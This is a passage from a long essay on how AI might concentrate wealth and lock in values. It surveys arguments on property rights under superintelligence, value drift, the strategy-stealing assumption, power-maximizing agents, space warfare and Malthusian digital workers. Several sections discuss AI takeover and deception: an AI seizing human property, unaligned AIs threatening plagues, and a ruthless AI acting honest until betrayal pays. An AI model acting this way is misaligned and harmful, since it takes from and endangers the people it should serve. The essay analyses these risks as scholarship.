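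Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, owners who follow something like this rule will almost certainly end up with almost everything. They advise people who start with little to take more risk than they would under the rule. Most who try this will go bust, but Trammell and Patel think it is the only hope of catching up.

### What taxes could change

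Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on capital, collected worldwide. They think that redistribution should be politically easier than it is now, as long as democracy lasts, because nobody will need large rewards to make them work hard. Albrecht replies that the tax would fall on workers. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax means that capital must earn 10 per cent before tax. Firms will use fewer machines until the remaining ones earn that much, and in the standard model workers with less equipment have lower wages. Albrecht has in mind the decades when wages still matter, since the tax can take little from wages once they are close to zero.

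Capital flight is a more lasting problem. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. At a 5 per cent return, it takes her about a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100 per cent, it takes less than a year. The low-tax country might then outgrow the countries trying to punish it, much as Davidson describes, so a tax that left out one large country could fail entirely.

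Several critics prefer a consumption tax, which doesn't discourage saving. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, reports the economist Tom Holden's argument that consumption inequality is the kind that matters. But an owner who reinvests everything pays nothing. Such a tax could support every person who owns no capital and still let patient owners take over the rest. Trammell and Patel concede in a later addition to their essay that a flat consumption tax wouldn't stop capital from concentrating.

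A minimum spending rule would limit how much patient owners can reinvest. American foundations must already spend 5 per cent of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 10 per cent therefore reinvests half its return, like the second group in the table. If it earned 100 per cent, the same rule would let it reinvest 95 per cent of its return, so the minimum would have to rise with returns. Mowshowitz expects a strict rule to cause colossal waste, because owners would destroy resources to count them as spent.

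He also asks why anyone with a nice apartment should mind that someone else owns the Andromeda galaxy. Stratechery doubts that owning the robots will matter much if the robots can give everybody everything. Both may be right about comfort, but ownership would still bring influence, because the galaxy's owner decides what happens in it.

### Whether anyone would honour the titles

The argument so far assumes that property rights survive. Mowshowitz lists this among the hidden assumptions of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, along with humans remaining the main owners and keeping control of what they own. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal title against a superintelligence to waving an index card at the sea. Stratechery finds it odd that AIs could become so capable and still obey the property law of 2025.

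Whether early ownership secures lasting influence depends largely on how many powerful agents there are. Beren Millidge points out that in a world with one ruler, people own things only for as long as the ruler allows it. Ownership has meaning independent of a ruler's wishes only if many agents trade under rules that none of them can set aside.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives economic reasons why even a greedy AI might not take everything. If people can flee from one AI to another, the AIs have to compete for them. If a single AI rules everyone, it has an interest in what people produce, so it does better to tax them than to ruin them. Rulers have often treated peasants this way. But both reasons depend on people producing something, and in a machine economy they produce almost nothing. An AI that seized a pensioner's shares would get the machines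 and all their future output, and would lose almost no production from the pensioner.

Ordinary politics could also undo the original ownership shares. If voters stay in charge, Mowshowitz expects them to redistribute extreme fortunes on a massive scale. If they don't, whoever holds power will decide which property claims to respect. Legal shares would last only under a state strong enough to enforce them but unwilling or unable to tax them away, and few states have met both conditions for long.

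If there were a 1 in 200 chance each year of an upheaval that wiped out existing claims, the odds would be even that one would happen within 139 years. That is a short time compared with the millennia in which Christiano's frozen shares would matter. But if returns were 100 per cent a year, patient owners could take 91 per cent of everything in only eight years. Influence could therefore become highly concentrated before political change could undo it, and the new owners would have strong reasons to prevent an upheaval.

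### Whether machines would keep their owners' values

Christiano's argument also depends on machines sharing their owners' goals and continuing to share them. Developers can't yet guarantee this. They train an AI with examples and rewards, then judge its values largely from its behaviour.

Small errors in passing goals from one generation of machines to the next would add up. If each generation devotes 99 per cent of its resources to the goals of the generation before, only 61 per cent still serves the original goals after 50 generations. If each devotes 99.9 per cent, 95 per cent still does. Fifty human generations take more than a thousand years, but an AI company that trained a new model every six months would produce fifty in 25 years. Millidge argues that even random drift would be bad for people, because nearly any change would move the machines' values away from human ones. He also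 sees an advantage in having many AIs, since a mistake in one need not be final and developers can learn from it when they build the next.

Hanson doubts that long life brings stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values still change a great deal. Software also reliably degrades, even though it doesn't age biologically.

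Software works less well over time mainly because everything around it changes while it stays the same. This suggests a dilemma for anyone who wants a faithful AI, since one that never learns will keep its values but become less and less competent, while learning may change those values.

### Institutions that do not die

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

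MacAskill describes how this might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A government trains an AI to enforce a constitution and designs its police and military robots to obey that constitution. The government also stores copies of the original AI in many places. The AIs that do the daily work can learn and change, but the government periodically loads the original to check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what they meant.

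Copying solves the problem of accidental damage. Suppose each stored copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and engineers compare five copies annually and restore any that differ from the majority. If the failures are independent, most of the copies will be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With 21 copies, the expected time before this happens is far longer than the age of the universe.

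Keeping copies of the original AI doesn't help with a flaw that was in the original, since every copy would have it, or with questions that the drafters never imagined. For example, a constitution that gives each person one vote doesn't settle how many votes two people have after merging their minds. The original AI would also have to judge successors that knew far more than it did, and a successor that had drifted might be able to persuade it to approve the change. Preserving a text for a million years looks feasible, but it is much less clear whether people could preserve a way of applying it.

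Holden Karnofsky, whose blog series argues that this may be the most important century in history, shares some of these doubts. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he says the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years is one of the weakest parts of his argument, and he calls his main treatment of it hand-wavy.

A temporary lock-in could still become permanent. In MacAskill's example, a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone had built an institution that could last forever.

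Influence could be fixed for good without a single ruler. Two countries could give their armies' AIs the shared goal of enforcing a treaty, if each could verify the other's AIs. Even without a treaty, shares of territory could last if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could take another's territory. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems. How people first divided them would then largely determine who held them in the distant future, though owners could still trade them or give them away.

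If governments auctioned the stars, the stars would go to those who were richest on the day of the sale. An owner who held 1 per cent of the world's machines at the transition but let her share fall to 0.1 per cent before the sale could expect to buy about 0.1 per cent of the stars.

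## Whether good values can keep up with values that seek only power

An owner who wants to keep her share of influence has to save as much as her most patient rivals, but that may not be enough, because an agent's values can also affect how fast its resources grow. If good values rule out some profitable strategies, or bring costs that other agents don't have, the people and AIs who hold them will lose influence however little they spend.

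The strategy-stealing assumption is that good values are at no disadvantage against values that seek only power. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, stated it for humans competing with unaligned AIs. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much influence. The influence must be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the very long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it.

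### A trick from board games

The name comes from the mathematics of games. Suppose the second player at noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, pretend it wasn't there, and follow that strategy herself. If the strategy later called for the square she had already taken, she could take any other free square. An extra cross never does harm, so she would win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. The argument needs only that any strategy open to him is also open to her, and she never has to watch him and copy his moves.

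A contest over the future has many players, and they don't take turns, so Christiano relies on a result from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. The result covers any number of players dividing a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose one of a hundred players is an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and the other 99 want things that people value. If each of the 99 chooses its actions in the same way as that AI, all hundred can expect equal shares, so the 99 together can expect 99 per cent of the total.

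The guarantee is weaker when the sides are closer in size. If good agents make up 60 per cent of the players and their rivals 40, the good agents can form only one group as large as the rivals'. That group will do as well as the rivals on average, so the rivals can expect at most half of the total, and the good agents are guaranteed only the other half. A minority is guaranteed nothing. In one of Taylor's games, each player names an option and everyone who named the most popular one shares the prize, so a majority that secretly agrees on a randomly chosen option will take nearly everything.

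Good agents also have to know how their rivals choose their actions, and the same method has to work for them from a different starting point. Taylor considers this a major problem. For example, a plan that depends on owning a chip factory doesn't help someone who owns a farm.

### Why the same plan might serve different goals

The assumption is plausible even without a theorem. An AI that wants people to flourish and one that wants paperclips both need energy, chips, allies and security. They should behave similarly until they use what they have gained for their different goals. As Christiano says, an aligned AI can copy an unaligned one exactly, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead".

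Wei Dai replied that people might have to give up too much control for this to work. For example, someone playing chess against a superhuman AI can see it gaining the better position, but can't stop it unless she lets her own AI choose her moves. Christiano answered that people needn't direct the details. Someone could tell her AI to make money and make sure that she stays in control of it. But she would then have to trust the AI with plans she couldn't check. The assumption therefore depends on alignment, and Christiano thinks misalignment is the most important way it could be false.

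He still treats the assumption as a reasonable default, but his readers are more doubtful. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 of them estimated the chance that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on, and the median answer was 28 per cent.

### Handicaps that come with good values

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. He separated the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good values from the disadvantages of having those values, which would remain even if alignment took no effort. Several of the disadvantages that he and Christiano list could also work in favour of good values.

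Alignment takes time and money, and a developer who skips it can move faster. Good values may also be harder to teach than simple ones, since it is easier to count clicks than to measure whether someone's life is going well. But a paperclip maximizer that builds a better AI also has to make sure its successor has the same goal. This may be easier because the goal is simpler, but only an agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the work.

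An AI whose values forbid lying or stealing must pass up some profitable actions, which can only hurt it in any single deal. Over many deals it may gain, because others will lend to it and share secrets with it. But a ruthless AI can get the same benefits by behaving honestly until betrayal is profitable enough. Honest values are therefore an advantage only if others can tell them from a good imitation, perhaps by inspecting the AI's design.

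The winning strategy might itself do harm. If the cheapest workers were minds that suffer, an agent that cared about suffering would have to pay more for workers that don't, or cause the suffering it wanted to prevent. Tyranny could pose the same problem if it proved more competitive than freedom. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century, which shows that decent arrangements can sometimes be the productive ones. But Carlsmith thinks this record is too short, and covers too few of the possible political systems, to show that free societies will always be the most competitive.

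People are also fragile, and an unaligned AI could exploit this by threatening to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems they need. An aligned AI has to keep people alive, partly so that they can work out what they want. Christiano points out that machines have weaknesses too, because they rely on complex infrastructure. A war that destroyed every chip factory might hurt a paperclip maximizer more than a farming village. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage and have their AIs revive them later, though he admits that most would hate the idea.

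A rival could also attack an aligned AI by changing its owner's mind, since the AI does whatever its owner wants. The owner could protect himself by avoiding all uncontrolled conversation, but few people would accept such a life. Some values may also be easier to spread than others, and Christiano imagines people falling for a simple ideology such as making the universe as complex as possible. But being hard to spread seems at least as likely to hurt bad values as good ones. Few people would give their savings to an AI that admitted it wanted to turn humans into paperclips, so it would have to lie and risk being found out.

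Reckless agents can use methods that careful ones refuse to use. Suppose a technology speeds up growth but has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying whoever uses it. Only about 37 per cent of its users would survive a century, so careful agents could come out ahead unless the extra growth made up for the losses. But if an accident would destroy everyone, careful agents would share the risk without getting the extra growth.

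Agents who don't mind destruction can also make better threats. In Christiano's example, 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 per cent can't copy this, because they want the world to survive. They also can't copy a surprise attack by a small group they don't suspect exists. Good agents might be able to commit to never giving in to threats, but that would work only if the agents making the threats believed it.

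Carlsmith concedes that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose a different rival to illustrate each handicap. One rival might be ruthless but clumsy, and another reckless but dependent on a single factory. Good values are almost certainly at a disadvantage against some possible set of values, but they will lose in practice only if a rival with a large overall advantage comes into existence and gets enough resources to use it.

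### Agents that want only to grow

Carlsmith worries most about rivals that want growth and resources for their own sake. He called such agents "locusts" in the talk, but regretted the insult and suggested "power maximizers" instead. They differ from a paperclip maximizer, which gathers resources only to make paperclips.

The difference matters when growth is wasteful. Suppose an agent with good values and a paperclip maximizer are racing to settle distant galaxies, and either could travel 1 per cent faster by burning nine tenths of every galaxy it reached. If both do this, neither gains on the other, and each has only a tenth of its galaxies left to use. They would stay level and keep everything if both agreed not to, so each would sign a treaty if it could check that the other was keeping to it.

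A power maximizer would refuse the treaty, because it would have to slow down to save nine tenths of each galaxy for a later use it doesn't have in mind. The good agent must then either fall behind or keep up by burning its own galaxies, which would destroy most of what it wanted to win. Carlsmith expects the same problem with arms control, because a power maximizer would be glad to have the weapons. Showing restraint in the hope of getting some in return wouldn't help either, and he compares it to cooperating with a leopard.

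Some bargains might still work with an agent that wants to control resources. It has good reason to avoid a war in which it would lose more than it could win, and it might slow its expansion in exchange for extra territory. But it would use the territory to grow, and could demand more the next time. Carlsmith's argument is therefore stronger for an agent that values expansion itself than for one that values what it owns.

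It is hard to see why anyone would build a power maximizer on purpose, since neither a person nor a paperclip maximizer would want one as a successor. Carlsmith answers that such agents could develop gradually. Money and power are useful for almost any goal, and an agent that starts to value them for their own sake may gain a slight advantage over those that don't. The automated firm that Christiano imagined in 2014, which pursues profit as an end in itself, would be partway to becoming a power maximizer.

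### What a small handicap costs

Suppose that agents with good values and their rivals start with equal resources. The rivals grow by 10 per cent in each period, and the good agents, held back slightly by their values, grow by 9.9 per cent. After t periods, the good agents' share is

1 / (1 + (1.1 / 1.099)^t).

The rivals take about 727 periods to double 100 times. By then the even split has become about 34 to 66. The table also gives the result if the good agents grow by only 9 per cent.

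| Rivals have doubled | Good agents' share if they grow by 9.9% | Good agents' share if they grow by 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 44 times | 43% | 5% |
| 80 times | 37% | 0.5% |
| 100 times | 34% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | practically nothing |

The world now uses about 20 trillion watts. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the whole output of the Sun, and about 80 times to match that of the Milky Way. A thousand doublings are impossible under known physics. If growth stops when the Milky Way is full, agents whose good values reduce their growth rate by 1% will still hold more than a third of everything, while those who lose 10% will hold almost nothing. Whether good values can keep up therefore depends on how large the handicap is, if there is one, and on how much growth remains.

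Growth can't stay exponential in space, because nothing travels faster than light. An agent that spreads in every direction at a constant speed controls a volume that increases with the cube of time. If two agents expand into separate regions and one is 1 per cent slower, the slower one will always have 97 per cent as much space as the other, or 49 per cent of the total. If they head for the same galaxies at close to the speed of light, the faster one will reach a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years earlier, and might take every distant galaxy. An early agreement about who may settle where could therefore matter much more than a small difference in speed, if the faster agent couldn't later break it.

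### Taking a galaxy from its owner

In the essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Millidge considers a war between two equally advanced civilisations. One controls all the energy of the Milky Way and the other controls Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. He assumes that neither can travel faster than light or otherwise break the known laws of physics.

Rob Wiblin, in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses the three weapons in Millidge's analysis. The attacker could combine lasers from all over its galaxy into a beam of 10^35 watts, which would arrive without warning and could blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But the attacker would be aiming at where its target was 2.5 million years ago, and the light would take another 2.5 million years to get there. The beam could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable,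 but would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept changing course.

Fast projectiles could steer towards their targets as they approached, but the defender could see them launch long before they arrived. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the warning would be about 280,000 years, and the defender would only have to push them slightly off course. An invading fleet would have to slow down, which would make it easy to see, and then fight a galaxy's industry with no supplies from home. A defender that moved its population into billions of small, wandering habitats could survive even a surprise attack. Millidge concludes that the attacker would probably use more resources in the war than it would gain from conquering the galaxy.

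Some of the physics in Millidge's essay is shaky. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of the essay, lists nine objections and finds that his treatment of diffraction, the spreading of a beam of light, is wrong by a factor of ten billion. By the usual formula, an infrared laser would need a mirror, or an array of mirrors, roughly 100 million kilometres wide to hit a spot 300 kilometres across in Andromeda. Needing such a large mirror makes attack harder, so the error does little to weaken Millidge's conclusion, and the review accepts that it may still hold.

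If he is right, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that space favours defenders, and estimated that leaving power maximizers alone would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. But the same advantage will protect power maximizers if they reach most galaxies first. Wiblin therefore expects a relatively brief rush for territory to decide nearly everything. The same commenter worried that a race to launch the first probes would put anyone who wanted to think before expanding at a disadvantage.

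Defenders might also have to give up some output to survive, because the most efficient giant structures might be too large to dodge attacks. There may also be weapons that no defence can stop. One possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter thought there might be a 40 per cent chance that some agent could trigger it. Conquerors would gain nothing from triggering it, but agents that don't mind destruction could threaten to do so.

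Millidge says his conclusion doesn't rule out two kinds of attack. A young civilisation that still clusters around stars and planets is an easy target, and an attacker may hate its enemy enough to attack even if it loses more than it gains. A power maximizer that wanted to own as much as possible would have the same reason as a paperclip maximizer not to attack. One that valued conquest for its own sake might attack anyway, though every war in which it lost more than it gained would weaken it.

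### When values might stop mattering to survival

Competition has shaped what people and animals want. Many AI researchers expect this to end, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent could want anything and still do whatever it took to survive. One online essay disagrees, and puts the chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely at more than 30 per cent.

The usual case for decoupling starts with self-control, and it relies again on the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that an agent that loves leisure can keep up with one that loves work if it looks far enough ahead. Such an agent will see that taking leisure now would make it lose, so it will work just as hard and take its leisure once the competition is over.

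According to the essay, the plan works only if the agent's values last until then. The agent will change itself many times and build many successors, and it has to check that each still wants leisure. An agent that is happy for any successor to flourish can skip these checks, try bold new designs and spread copies of itself more freely. Britain lost its American colonies, but they became so powerful that Britain's language and institutions are more influential than if it had never risked founding them.

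There is also pressure in the other direction, because agents that copy themselves faithfully have more descendants like themselves. The essay's writer expects competition to favour some intermediate degree of faithfulness, often less than the greatest possible. The writer doesn't expect a single ruler to end the process, because the parts of the ruler's organisation would still compete with one another.

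One commenter thought that checking a successor's loyalty would soon take a trivial share of an AI's resources. A thousand years after the first superintelligence, AIs would have the energy of whole stars for computation and would long since have learned how to align a successor. Creating a disloyal one would be a disaster, so they would willingly use ten times the resources the checks required. The writer answered that alignment might get harder as the minds being aligned became more capable. A superintelligence could perhaps align a human-level mind in five minutes, but aligning another superintelligence might always take new ideas.

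They disagree, in effect, about whether faithfulness sets a side back once or lowers its growth rate. If two sides start level and one uses a tenth of its resources to solve alignment permanently, its share falls to 47 per cent and stays there. If faithfulness instead lowers its growth rate by a tenth while growth lasts, its share falls to 5 per cent after 44 doublings and keeps falling. Even a lower growth rate would do limited damage if the difference were small or growth ended soon.

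The best evidence comes from living things and is mixed. According to the essay, the most powerful societies today aren't the ones that try hardest to control what their members think. But societies can't inspect or copy minds, while AIs might be able to. Another commenter pointed out that tens of trillions of cells cooperate in a human body, although each would leave more descendants in the short run if it multiplied without restraint. Bodies suppress this competition well enough to last for decades, but they sometimes fail and develop cancer.

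### Limits on competition, and what they risk

Carlsmith doubts that the strategy-stealing assumption holds against power maximizers, and his remedy is to limit competition. An authority, or an agreement among many agents, could forbid anyone to create a power maximizer, or stop any that appeared from growing large enough to matter. It could go further and restrict reproduction, space settlement, weapons or new technology.

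Nearly everyone with another aim has a reason to help enforce a ban on agents that seek only power, because such agents would outcompete those that want paperclips, art or a quiet life. The enforcers might also have plenty of time. A power maximizer that starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 9 per cent, would take about 500 years to match everyone else's combined resources. The enforcers would have much less time if the maximizer could hide, reach new territory first or win by a surprise attack.

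How much control would be worth accepting depends partly on how bad the alternative is. Carlsmith thinks power maximizers might not leave a dead universe, since they would need spaceships and great intelligence, and any mind that can model itself and the world may turn out to be conscious. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and suspects that kindness would extend only to those strong enough to return it. The essay on decoupling includes a rough guess that a future shaped by continuing competition among AIs would be worth about a tenth as much as one in which humans stayed in control. Carlsmith gives no figure, but thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad.

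Carlsmith also fears the remedy, a central authority that decides which minds may exist. He compares it to Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Such an authority has to judge minds before they have done anything wrong, and it may be cruel or mistaken. It might also behave like an old guild, keeping out newcomers who would do better, until the world stopped learning and every place was much like every other. Carlsmith warns that people who support central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and then get a different one.

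Carlsmith isn't sure that lasting control is possible. The authority would have to let minds grow and change without letting them drift towards wanting power for its own sake. If it also held back its own civilisation's growth, aliens who had accepted no such limits might one day overwhelm it, though he guesses that life is too rare for any to be within reach. He still thinks that the best futures would need a good deal of control, at least over power maximizers. The people or AIs in charge would also have to watch one another, because officials who want power for its own sake may be the most likely to rise.

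## What intense competition does to wages, minds and values

Competition among AIs could squeeze out good values even if nobody seeks power, because it could leave workers only enough to survive. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to the bare cost of living whenever population can grow faster than output. He has looked wrong for two centuries because output has grown faster than population and people have become much richer. Bostrom's explanation is that most people want only a few children and each child takes about fifteen years to grow up. Digital workers might have neither limitation. The economist Bryan Caplan, who calls Malthus's model a "colossal failure" for biological humans, agrees in a post for Econlib that it would apply once we could copy minds like software.

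### How copying lowers wages

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a digital worker, and the copy can start work at once.
2. Making another copy pays as long as the copy earns more than it costs to run.
3. Every extra copy competes for the same work and pushes the wage down.
4. Copying stops paying only when the wage has fallen to the running cost.

Suppose a digital lawyer costs $1 an hour to run, and a million of them earn $10 an hour each. Each additional million lawyers lowers the hourly wage by $1.

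| Copies at work | Hourly wage | Hourly gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 | $9 |
| 4 million | $7 | $6 |
| 7 million | $4 | $3 |
| 10 million | $1 | nothing |

If the number of copies doubles every month, the wage reaches $1 in a little over three months. If customers then come to want ten times as much legal work at every price, the wage rises, but it falls back to $1 once copying brings the number of lawyers to 100 million. If cheaper hardware cuts the running cost to 10 cents, the wage falls to 10 cents too. This is a Malthusian condition, in which each worker earns only what it costs to keep it running.

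If a company owns the lawyers, their "wage" is the price customers pay for their work, and the company keeps the $9 surplus while it lasts. In Hanson's 1994 essay, the lawyers are uploads who own themselves. A copy with no savings can borrow money to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its wages, so a lack of savings doesn't slow the copying.

Training adds little to the wage when its cost is spread over many copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that each job would pay the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good workers to compete for it. If training a lawyer costs $10,000 and each copy works 1,000 hours, training adds $1 to the hourly wage with ten copies and a thousandth of a cent with a million.

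The argument fails if one owner controls every copy. In the example, a sole owner would stop at 5 million copies, where the wage is $6 and the profit is $25 million an hour. A single rival with an equally good lawyer to copy might break this monopoly. Governments could also limit copying or set a minimum wage, though the work could then move to a country that did neither. Bostrom adds that a guaranteed income for every upload would quickly bankrupt any state that allowed unlimited copying. If copies doubled every day, one person claiming the income would become a billion claimants in a month.

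### What a person could still earn

Human wages might rise before they fall. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson modelled an economy in which machines take over jobs gradually. While machines do only a few jobs, they make people in the remaining jobs more productive, and wages rise. Once they do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* is more hopeful. It argues that people will still be able to do everything they can do now, and that as long as robots are better at some jobs than at others, both sides gain from trade. In the simplest models, human wages then rise, although it accepts that they could also fall to zero.

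Gains from trade give human work some value, but not necessarily enough to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points to land and energy, which investment can't create. Suppose the land and energy that keep one woman alive could run twenty digital workers, each as productive as she is. To outbid them, she would have to earn as much as all twenty combined. She could live comfortably if she owned the land, but probably not if she had to pay rent out of her wages.

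### Hanson's economy of emulated minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) described a whole society in this condition. Its workers are "ems", short for brain emulations, which he had called uploads in 1994. By the time companies have scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be at most about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. The digital lawyers would then earn between $1 and $4 an hour.

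Most of the wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. These people are about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. Their copies are workaholics who may work twelve hours of their subjective day. Short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. The economy doubles every few weeks. Humans can no longer earn wages, but they live well on their investments. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that a typical em would think a thousand times as fast as a human and that the whole era might last only a year or two, which such an em would experience as at least a thousand years.

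Hanson judges this world tolerable, and in some ways good. Ems are poor only in the sense that they have little left after paying for their hardware. They needn't suffer hunger, pain, sickness or dirt, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. They see a spur's ending as something they won't remember rather than as a death. Nearly all animals and most humans before the industrial era also lived near subsistence, and in *Lift Up Your Eyes* he answers people who find such a life horrifying by saying that "poor folks do smile". He also thinks it good that there would be so many ems, most of whom would find their lives worth living.

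That last point is weaker than it sounds, because employers would have chosen to copy ems who don't mind the conditions. Their contentment would be real, but it wouldn't show that the conditions were good by anyone else's standards.

Caplan's review for Econlib (2016) is harsher. He says that no parent would be comforted to hear that their child will live as nearly every animal has. He also asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain. Hanson had argued that pain probably doesn't motivate people well, since employers in advanced industries hardly ever use it. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they worked hard because they feared execution.

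Hanson also answers in his book that there is little profit in owning slaves when free workers cost almost nothing. This holds only if slaves produce no more than free workers. If fear raised an em's output by a fifth, its owner would gain 20 cents for every dollar of work, and rivals would be under pressure to use fear too.

But Caplan also expects employers to copy the most docile people they can find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Such people would need few threats, which makes the prediction about torture less likely. Copying them would also make much of Hanson's detail doubtful, since Hanson infers how ems will behave from how ordinary people do.

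Docility matters to the human owners too. Caplan points out that many generations of ems would pass in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within the year would be about 40 per cent. He thinks docile ems wouldn't seize it.

### Which values get copied

Wages stop falling when workers would rather not exist than work for less, or when a lower wage wouldn't cover their hardware. Hanson argued in 1994 that workers' own standards wouldn't hold wages up for long, because the capable few who value life even when it is hard would accept the least and keep copying themselves. Lenders would speed this up by looking for people with extreme or pliable values, who are the most likely to repay.

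Hanson expects the advantage to go to whoever gets the best long-term return on investment, not necessarily to the uploads that most want copies of themselves. An upload that copies itself recklessly becomes numerous for a while and then runs out of money. Investment includes leisure, so rest that makes a worker more productive would survive, but he expects "frills" that don't pay for themselves to disappear.

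Poverty makes this selection much harsher than the competition between owners of capital. An owner whose wealth grows 1 per cent more slowly than her rivals' loses her share gradually and may still be rich when growth ends. A worker that earns $1 an hour and pays $1 an hour for its hardware has no margin. If it spends one working hour in ten on music, it falls short by an average of 10 cents an hour and can continue only until its savings run out.

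### Could competition eliminate consciousness?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines how competition might eliminate whole human-like minds. Uploads in his scenario can rent mental skills from one another. An upload that seldom needs arithmetic stops doing its own and buys time on a specialist module. Later it hires modules for language, and finally for decisions about its own life. Modules that follow a common standard spread because they can work with more customers. Uploads that insist on doing all their own thinking lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually, only modules and vast assemblies of them may be left.

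If none of these is conscious, the society has enormous wealth and advanced technology but nobody to enjoy them. Bostrom calls such a society "uninhabited". He doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their lives can go well or badly.

For this to happen, minds split into modules must work more cheaply than whole minds, and neither the modules nor the systems built from them can be conscious. There must also be no conscious mind that can do the same work at the same price. Bostrom allows that the modules might have to fit one another so closely that human-sized minds would remain the most efficient, but he claims we have no good reason to be confident that they would, which seems right.

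Hanson thinks ems are fairly safe from this, because the brain is too complicated to redesign. He expects them to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but not whole human capacities. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness, Hanson replied that no known part of the brain could be cut out to do that. His answer applies only to minds copied from brains, since engineers who design an AI from scratch may never make it conscious in the first place.

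In Bostrom's other scenario, workers could remain conscious but live miserably, doing endless drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Much animal display serves to attract mates, which digital minds may not need to do, and they could prove their abilities more efficiently through an audit than by writing poems. Some display is also pure waste, like the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their wealth to outdo one another.

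Bostrom's remedy is to tax outsourced thinking and subsidise minds that can enjoy life. If an assembly of modules does for $1 what a whole mind does for $1.25, a tax of 25 cents would let the whole mind compete. But a country that did this alone would pay 25 per cent more than its rivals for thinking, and would gradually fall behind them. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could sustain such a policy.

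### What selection needs

Bostrom's scenarios apply a more general claim, that competition removes whatever doesn't help its owner compete. Alexander (2014) gives the best-known statement of this claim in the essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He imagines rats on an island with so much food that they have time for art. They multiply until food runs short. Rats that give up art to search for food then leave more descendants than the others, until no rat makes art. He thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have protected human values so far, and that technology will weaken all three.

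*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume perfectly selfish agents, and that niceness can win if agents are only 95 per cent selfish. This is a good reply when people can agree on rules, since a little goodwill may be enough to get the rules enforced. It is weaker for the rats, because if those that share their food leave fewer young, the 5 per cent of generosity will dwindle too.

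To see whether AIs would be in the rats' position, it helps to know what natural selection requires. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Inheritance:** later individuals resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks calls this retention.
- **Differences in reproduction:** some kinds spread faster than others.

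None of these requires genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned the slow and insecure Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome.

The Price equation, which he cites, shows how the conditions work together. If z is a trait and w is the number of copies an individual leaves, the average of z changes in one generation by

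Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where a bar means an average. The covariance term measures selection, and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures how much the trait changes between an individual and its copies.

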